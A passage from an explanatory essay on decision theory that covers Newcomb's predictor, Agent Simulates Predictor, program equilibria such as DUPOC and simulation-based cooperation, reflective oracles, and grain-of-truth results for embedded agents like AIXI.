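Newcomb's predictor is compatible with these theorems. They allow one device to infer another as long as the second doesn't also infer the first, and they concern devices guaranteed to answer every question of a certain kind correctly. The predictor has to answer only one question about the agent, and be right only most of the time. The theorems do rule out a world in which the agent and predictor are independent and each is infallible about the other.

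### A copy of you inside the predictor

If the predictor works by simulating you, you might be the simulation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses this idea to defend one-boxing. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, he points out that you could base your choice on anything in your memory. He imagines someone who thinks of a summer camp, a counsellor and a candy bar, counts 27 letters in the words, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict such a choice reliably, a predictor must be able to predict anything you might base it on. Aaronson therefore thinks it must be running what amounts to a copy of you, and you can't tell whether you are the original or the copy.

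The possibility that you are the predictor's simulated copy gives even a follower of CDT a reason to take one box. If you are the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box. If you want the original to be rich, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 if you are the copy and loses $1,000 if you are the original, so it is better whenever your credence that you are the copy is above about 0.1%.

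But a predictor may not need a complete copy of you. One of Aaronson's commenters suggested that simulating a small part of the brain might be enough, and that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether you knew and accepted it. A statistical predictor like the one Neal describes doesn't contain a copy of anyone, so Aaronson's argument gives a follower of CDT no reason to take only one box when facing it.

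### Agent Simulates Predictor

A predictor that reasons about an agent without running it also causes trouble for logical decision theories. The forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* discusses a problem by Gary Drescher, now known as Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it knows how much the agent can compute and which theory it follows. This is updateless decision theory, the logical decision theory that Wei Dai proposed. The story then goes as follows:

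1. The agent runs the predictor's program and finds out the forecast.
2. The forecast now has probability 1, whatever the agent supposes about its own choice. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more.
3. The predictor works out by general reasoning that the agent will go through steps 1 and 2. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The agent's simulation correctly shows that the box is empty, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

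An agent with a slower computer couldn't have completed step 1. If it followed the same theory, it could have treated the forecast as depending on its decision, taken one box and found the million. The faster agent ends up with $999,000 less because of its extra computing power.

The post models this with programs that search for proofs. One program uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The other uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. The agent searches for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and performs the act in the first proof it finds. The predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do.

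Suppose the agent uses set theory but can check proofs only up to a certain length, while the predictor can search all the proofs of Peano arithmetic. The agent can prove that it will take one box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it will. It then proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, takes one box and gets the money.

If the agent and predictor exchange axioms and computing power, the agent takes both boxes. It can now search all proofs in Peano arithmetic, so it learns the forecast, but its axioms are too weak to show that the predictor's reasoning is sound. A commenter suggested that two-boxing might be correct here, since the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves one-boxing leads to $0 and never proves it leads to $1,000,000.

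People disagree about whether a decision theory should handle such cases. Some think the problem is unfair in the sense defined earlier, because the payoff depends on how an agent computes as well as on what it does. To others it seems fair, because in a long series of such problems, a predictor that learned from earlier rounds would eventually learn the agent's policy, whatever the agent's code looked like.

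Dai thinks the case matters because bargaining can have the same structure. In the earlier game, two players name amounts that must not add up to more than $10. If you play against an agent that can simulate you perfectly, you can name $9 and rely on the agent to foresee this and settle for $1, so the better predictor gets less. Dai also doubts that the case is unsolvable, since an agent could first work out what kind of problem it faces and then use a suitable theory. Another participant expects any theory that does well in this case to do badly in others.

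The agent could try to solve this by committing to one-boxing before it runs the predictor. If the predictor can work out that the agent will keep this commitment, it fills the box. But the commitment costs the agent $1,000 if the forecast doesn't depend on its policy, for instance because the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. As in the calculation for Meacham's theory, committing is worthwhile if the probability that the forecast depends on the policy is above 0.1%. The agent has to estimate this probability without finding out the forecast, and it is unclear how much computing it should do before committing.

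### Yudkowsky's regress

The rule for filling the box in Agent Simulates Predictor is simple, since it depends only on what the predictor expects the agent to do. Yudkowsky described a harder case in a post about problems that his timeless decision theory couldn't solve. His theory works if the other party's act depends only on your choice. This dependence is part of the rules in Newcomb's problem, and it follows from symmetry in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself.

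Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma can predict each other. You want to cooperate only with a player who will cooperate if and only if you do, since you would do better by defecting against someone who cooperates unconditionally. But the other player has the same condition. Your choice therefore depends on how their choice depends on yours, which depends on how your choice depends on theirs, and so on.

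The number of possible rules grows quickly with each level. Each player can cooperate or defect, so a rule for responding to the other player's act can take four forms: always cooperate, always defect, copy, or do the opposite. A rule for responding to those four rules can take 2⁴ = 16 forms, and a rule for responding to those sixteen can take 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Each player wants a rule one level above the other's, but they can't both have one.

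Yudkowsky's shortcut is to appeal to symmetry. If both players know that they reason the same way about the same problem, each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. One commenter objected that if we may argue from symmetry, we don't need timeless decision theory for the prisoner's dilemma. The reply was that a player can use this argument under timeless decision theory but not under CDT. Another objection was that two players with the same strategy may act differently if the strategy involves chance.

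Symmetry doesn't help when the players have different options. Yudkowsky said that he had no general way to resolve the regress in such cases.

### Programs that refer to themselves

Programs offer a way around this ladder of rules, because a program can take any program as input, including itself. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can always refer to its own code. For any computable procedure Q with two inputs, there is a program p such that, for every input y,

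p(y) = Q(p, y).

So if you write instructions that mention "my own code", some program carries them out. One way to build such a program is to store its text inside it, with a gap where the stored text belongs. The program can then rebuild its full text by filling the gap with a copy of the stored text.

Kleene's theorem lets a program refer to its own code, but it doesn't guarantee that the program will halt. A program with the instructions "run my own code on this input and output the opposite" runs forever. The theorem therefore leaves open whether two programs that predict each other will halt, or what they will output if they do.

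In an interview by Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld describes some programs that do halt. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can either take $1 or give the other player $3. They get $3 each if both give and $1 each if both take. Each player submits a program that reads the other program's code and then chooses for the player. Oesterheld thinks this could be a fairly literal model of how AI systems deployed by different people might interact.

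The simplest way to achieve cooperation is to submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they get $3 each. A player who switches to any other program gets at most $1, so neither gains by switching. The two programs therefore form a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

This equilibrium is fragile because a single extra space in one program makes both defect. It is also one of many. Ann could submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time if Bob's program always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. If Bob accepts these terms, Ann averages $3.40 and he averages $1.80. If he refuses, he gets at most $1. In this game, such programs can support any outcome in which each player gets at least the $1 they would get from mutual defection.

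### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists this program as DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of opponent cooperation". Two copies cooperate rather than loop forever, even though each has to reason about the other's search. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which applies to Peano arithmetic and similar sets of axioms. If the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true", they also prove S.

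Let S be the statement that both copies cooperate. If S is provable, each copy will find a proof that the other cooperates, so each will cooperate and S will be true. This implication follows from the code, so the axioms can prove it. By Löb's theorem, they can therefore prove S. Each copy then finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. Extra spaces in the code make no difference because the proof concerns what the programs do.

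In the argument, each program can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program could finish doing. According to Oesterheld, Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two programs can still cooperate in this way if each checks proofs only up to some length. The two length limits can differ, as long as both are large enough.

Löb's theorem allows only one outcome when two copies of a program play each other, but that outcome depends on how the program was written. If the program searches for a proof that its opponent *defects*, and defects if it finds one, the same reasoning leads both copies to defect. Oesterheld concludes that the program has to look for the good outcome first.

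That advice doesn't help when the players disagree about which outcome is good. Suppose Ann and Bob want to spend the evening together, but Ann prefers the opera and Bob prefers a boxing match. Ann's program chooses the opera if it can prove that Bob's program will, and boxing otherwise. Bob's program chooses boxing if it can prove that Ann's will, and the opera otherwise. To prove that Bob's program chooses the opera, Ann's program would have to prove that Bob's search fails. But if the axioms were inconsistent, they would prove everything and no search would fail. Proving that a search fails would therefore prove that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. Both searches fail, so Ann goes to the boxing match and Bob goes to the opera.

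DUPOC also differs from the player Yudkowsky described, because it cooperates with an opponent that cooperates with everyone. A program in the 2022 note comes closer to his condition. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would probably defect against a program that always defects.

Oesterheld doubts that we can prove much about the programs people use in practice. Filan thinks of the proofs as a model of agents who have good beliefs about each other, but he isn't sure that Löb's theorem would still apply to such beliefs.

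### Simulation that sometimes stops

Oesterheld published a program in 2019 that uses simulation instead of proof. With a small probability ε, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates its opponent's response to it and makes the same move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, explains why two copies halt. Each simulated copy may start another simulation, but eventually one of them cooperates outright. The copy that simulated it then cooperates too, and so does every copy above it.

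If ε is 0.1, there are 10 levels on average, counting the original program. The chance of more than 50 levels is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

An opponent who always defects still benefits from the 10% of cases in which the program cooperates outright. In the game described above, this opponent averages $1 + 0.1 × $3 = $1.30. An opponent who always cooperates does better, getting $3. The table compares the three programs.

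| Opponent | Program that compares code | DUPOC | Oesterheld's program (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| A copy with an extra space | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates 10% of the time |

Oesterheld's program needs random numbers and an opponent whose code it can run. Here too, the programmer determines what two copies will do. If the program defected outright with probability ε, two copies would always defect.

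The method may also never finish when there are more than two players. If each of three programs simulates each of the other two with probability 0.9, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average. Ten levels down, there are about 357 simulations on average.

An agent that does the opposite of the forecast can halt in this way as well, though the predictor then does no better than guessing. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing outright 10% of the time and otherwise runs the agent. The agent runs the predictor with fresh random numbers and does the opposite of what that run forecasts. If f is the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, then

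f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − f),

which gives f ≈ 0.53. Both programs halt, but the forecast is right only about half the time.

### Reflective oracles

As the chance of stopping early gets smaller, f approaches 1/2. A *reflective oracle* gives this answer without any simulation. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced this idealised device in 2015. You can ask it whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if the program uses random numbers and consults the same oracle. If the program is sure to halt, the oracle answers yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

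Suppose the contrary agent asks the oracle whether it will take one box with probability greater than 1/2, takes both boxes if the answer is yes, and takes one box if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the agent would never take one box, and if the oracle always answered no, the agent would always take one box, so both answers would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the agent takes one box with probability exactly 1/2, and a random answer is correct. This is a fixed point, much like the traveller's credence of 7/16 in going to Aleppo.

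No ordinary program can do everything a reflective oracle does, but *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*. That is, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the oracle's behaviour, though you may never know whether it has settled.

A reflective oracle guarantees that predictions are consistent, but there may be more than one consistent set of predictions. Suppose two players each ask the oracle whether the other will cooperate with probability greater than 1/2, and cooperate if the answer is yes. They both cooperate if the oracle answers yes to both, and both defect if it answers no to both. The oracle is right in either case, so the players' code doesn't determine what they will do. Filan makes the same point when he says simple mutual simulation could work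 with a reflective oracle, "depending on the reflective oracle".

### Agents that learn to predict each other

The programs above can read each other's code. Recent work uses reflective oracles to design ideal agents that learn about each other from experience instead. Such an agent starts with a prior over hypotheses, and the standard guarantee that it will learn to predict the other agents holds only if that prior gives the truth positive probability. Finding a prior that does this for every agent at once is called the *grain of truth problem*. Hutter's original AIXI doesn't have such a prior. It considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI isn't computable because AIXI itself isn't.

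*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) studies this problem for players who may not know the rules of their game. It treats each player as an agent in an environment that consists of the game and the other players. The players know only that the game belongs to some countable class, and the paper makes almost no assumptions about the structure of those games.

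In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) have each agent also predict its own actions. The agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that contain it and everybody else. Using reflective oracles, they show that such an agent's prior can contain a grain of truth. These agents form consistent predictions of each other, which ends the regress of "I predict that you predict that I predict".

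Predicting its own acts also affects how the agent chooses. Like Solomonoff's, its prior favours universes with short descriptions, and a universe with two copies of one program takes less code to describe than a universe with two unrelated programs. If each program takes 1,000 bits, the universe with two copies saves almost 1,000 bits and is roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable under the prior. The agent therefore expects others to resemble it and treats its own acts as evidence about theirs. It chooses as EDT recommends, so it cooperates with an identical copy in a prisoner's dilemma.

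Meulemans and colleagues think their framework supports the view that this kind of reasoning is rational for an agent that is part of the world it is predicting. But a follower of CDT can accept all the agent's predictions and still defect, because their own act doesn't causally affect the other player's.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that their agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent follows the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. This narrows the possible outcomes, but sometimes leaves more than one. An agent that never cooperates may never learn what cooperating would have led to, much like an agent with one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors.

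*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to agents that are part of their world, but identifies the agent's unlimited computing power as a serious limitation. It leaves unclear how the agent would treat a chance to improve itself, and it also means the approach doesn't solve Agent Simulates Predictor. That problem arises because one party can compute more than the other, whereas agents that share a reflective oracle can all ask it the same questions.
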